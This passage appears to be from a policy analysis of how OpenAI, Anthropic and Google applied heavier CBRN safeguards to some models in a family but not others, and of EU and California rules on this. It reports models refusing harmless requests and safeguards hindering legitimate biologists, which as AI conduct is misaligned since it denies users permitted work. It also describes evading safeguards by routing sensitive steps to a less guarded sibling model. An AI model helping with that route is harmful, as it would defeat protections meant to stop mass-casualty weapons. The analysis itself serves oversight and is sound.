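For GPT-5, even that gain is hard to see for customers. ChatGPT offered models at both safeguard levels in one product, and OpenAI did not advertise gpt-5-main to scientists as a less restricted choice. OpenAI probably benefited most, because it avoided running its monitors on the fast models, though how much it saved is unknown.

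Anthropic later sold Sonnet 4.5 with the heavier safeguards at Sonnet 4's price. The public record does not show whether it could have done the same with Sonnet 4 in May. If it could have, the split saved money but did little to keep the product range broad. If not, the split let Anthropic sell Sonnet 4 on its usual terms for the four months before Sonnet 4.5 came out.

### Google's narrower release of Deep Think

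Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, six days before GPT-5. Deep Think is a reasoning model in the Gemini 2.5 family that works on several ideas in parallel before it answers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach an "early warning" threshold.

That threshold is below what Google calls a critical capability level, the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without suitable protections. A model reaches the first such level for CBRN if it can give a "low-resourced actor" significant help that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties. Google had not determined whether Deep Think had reached this level, but it added safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done for Opus 4.

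Google's finding relied most on expert judgment. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. In other tests, the model often gave more detailed answers than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently get through all the key steps. In interim results from outside testers, it made errors that only an expert would recognise.

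In its technical report *Gemini 2.5*, Google concluded that versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the family's main model, up to mid-June had reached no critical capability level. An outside team role-playing chemical and biological attackers had found Pro's instructions too general to enable an attack. Google had not yet arranged outside safety testing of the smaller Flash models, because it reserved that programme for its most capable models.

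Google's protections for Deep Think resembled its competitors'. Google blocked dangerous answers, reviewed suspicious use afterwards with automated systems and then people, and could close accounts. In the card, Google presented these as measures for Deep Think and did not specify whether they also covered Pro.

The bigger difference was in who could use the model. Google limited Deep Think to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, who got a fixed number of prompts a day and switched it on from within Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. 9to5Google reported that the plan cost $249.99 a month in the United States and allowed "a few prompts" a day. Google planned to offer API access only to trusted testers in the following weeks, whereas Opus 4 and gpt-5-thinking were open to API customers from the start.

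Google DeepMind counted the limit on prompts as part of its defence because making a weapon would take many interactions. The limit can slow an attacker but is unlikely to stop one. At five prompts a day, for example, someone who needed 60 answers would have them in 12 days. Anthropic and OpenAI both expected an attacker to need help for weeks or months anyway. The delay helps mainly by giving reviewers more time to notice a pattern.

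Google's launch comes closest to showing a weaker sibling that was not held back for the stronger one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already generally available when Deep Think came out, and Google had announced Deep Think at its I/O conference in the spring and tried it with trusted testers first. But Deep Think is an addition to an existing family and might well have come later anyway. Safety may also have been only one reason for its narrow availability, because parallel reasoning takes a lot of computing power and Google sells it as a premium feature.

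In July 2026, Google indicated that it would not launch a model without appropriate mitigations once the model had reached a critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). It was also giving trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity groups wider access to its models. Google's framework classes these as "low-risk" restricted releases, not public deployments. A developer can therefore still put a model to some use while holding it back from the public, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

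### How far the heavier safeguards stayed on one tier

Whether the split kept GPT-5 broad depends on whether one counts models or questions. OpenAI's monitors covered every GPT-5 model in the API except the smallest, but most ChatGPT questions went to a fast model that the monitors didn't cover.

Covering gpt-5-thinking-mini made the boundary less tidy but safer, and it cost OpenAI some of the savings from the split.

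The boundary was also likely to be temporary. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model "in the near future". Once one model has both abilities, a developer has to monitor all of its traffic or decide case by case which answers need checking. OpenAI's fast models stayed below the High level for nine months.

Anthropic kept its real-time filters on the Opus line for about four months before adding them to Sonnet 4.5. Its security work was never limited to Opus, because most of it applied to the whole company. Limiting safeguards to one model line therefore worked only for the measures that cost money on every request, and only for those four months.

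### Objections to splitting a family

Developers draw these lines themselves and have a financial interest in where they fall. Ho and Berg worried about this incentive, and METR made a related complaint about OpenAI's secret criteria for High capability. A developer could set the line just above its most popular model, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

The developers' later decisions partly answer the question, though this is an inference that none of them has argued. Anthropic put filters on Sonnet 4.5 without raising the price, OpenAI monitored a model it had not named as High, and Google reported a warning about its own premium product. A company that cared only about sales would probably have done none of these things. But in each case the safeguards already existed and were relatively cheap to extend. Good conduct in those cases also doesn't make up for the missing evidence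 on gpt-5-main.

A user who meets a refusal can turn to the less guarded sibling. The outside reviewers of the gpt-oss study raised a similar problem when they asked OpenAI to test open and hosted models together. Switching is even easier between siblings, since both may be available from the same account. When Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5, it even encouraged customers to combine the two, suggesting that Sonnet 4.5 could break a complex problem into steps and direct a team of Haiku 4.5 models to complete them. Someone could misuse that arrangement by asking the more guarded model for a harmless-looking plan and sending the sensitive steps to the less guarded one.

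Anthropic argues that switching to the weaker model would do an attacker little good because that model cannot give meaningful help. It wrote that Haiku 4.5 posed "only limited risks" in the production of CBRN weapons, and it had reached a similar view of Sonnet 4. But as Stein-Perlman pointed out about Sonnet 4, a model can be weaker than its sibling and still be dangerous, so Anthropic's argument depends on the quality of its tests.

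OpenAI considered a similar risk, that users might combine individually harmless information from several sessions. It judged the risk low because novices had gained no significant uplift in a test of its safeguards. It did not report whether those novices could also consult gpt-5-main. None of the developers has published the most direct test of this problem, in which people would use a guarded model and its unguarded sibling together.

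Smaller models also catch up quickly, and Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about open models. Anthropic used the trend to promote Haiku 4.5, writing that "What was recently at the frontier is now cheaper and faster". The software company Augment found that Haiku 4.5 achieved 90% of Sonnet 4.5's performance on one coding evaluation. A year later, Haiku 5.5 matched or beat Sonnet 5 on four automated biology tests within about four months of Sonnet 5's release.

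When a smaller model catches up with a larger one, a developer can change which models get the heavier safeguards, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did. Which model the smaller one has caught up with also matters. Sonnet 4 never had the heavier safeguards, so Haiku 4.5 did not make a restricted ability freely available by matching it. It would be worrying if a small model without those safeguards matched a model that had them. Haiku 4.5 came fairly close to Opus 4, which had them, on one long virology task but was far behind on the other.

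The published results therefore contain no clear example of that failure. They suggest that a decision to leave one tier unguarded becomes outdated within months and that the next decision needs new evidence. Anthropic tested its small models less thoroughly than its large ones. This makes sense while the small models are well behind the frontier, but it becomes riskier as the gap closes.

The last objection is that unnecessary safeguards obstruct legitimate biologists. AI researchers protested in 2026 when Fable 5 sent biology questions to a weaker model, and the 2025 laboratory trial that found no significant benefit for novices supports the suspicion that some earlier precautions came too soon. The developers acknowledge this drawback, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on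 a measure of following instructions while remaining safe.

A split is one of the better remedies for this, because biologists can use the unguarded sibling without asking permission. But it is incomplete, because the sibling is weaker and scientists most need the stronger model for the hardest research questions. Exemptions for vetted users fill that gap mainly for established laboratories. If the safeguards on the stronger model really are unnecessary, the only full remedy is to remove them.

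### Assessment by model or by family

Current rules in the European Union and California require assessment of each model but do not require siblings to have the same safeguards. The details of the EU rules are in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 between the Claude 4 and GPT-5 launches. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act.

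The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Each signatory defines tiers of risk and describes the protections it would need for each. This resembles the developers' own policies, and two sibling models in different tiers could have different protections. Signatories also accept that precautions should be proportionate, and that targeted measures can reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

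The chapter is also relevant to products such as Deep Think and gpt-5-thinking-pro, which improve a model's answers by using more computing power for each one. Samwald and colleagues say an assessment should take that computing power into account, so a developer could not properly clear a model by testing it only at its quickest setting.

The code has exemptions that can cover models in the same family. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but they can skip this step for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they also need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

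This is close to how Anthropic cleared Haiku 4.5 and has the same weakness, but with less outside checking to catch an inherited error. The exemption may also mean the public learns least about the lower tier, where evidence was already scarce for GPT-5.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the 2025 launches. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new "frontier model" or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must include a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They may do this in a system card, so sibling models can share a document, as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did.

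The law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations used in training. A small sibling could fall below that threshold while the larger model is above it. The developer would then have no duty under this part of the law to report on the smaller model, which is the cheapest, the most widely available and the most likely to have lighter safeguards.
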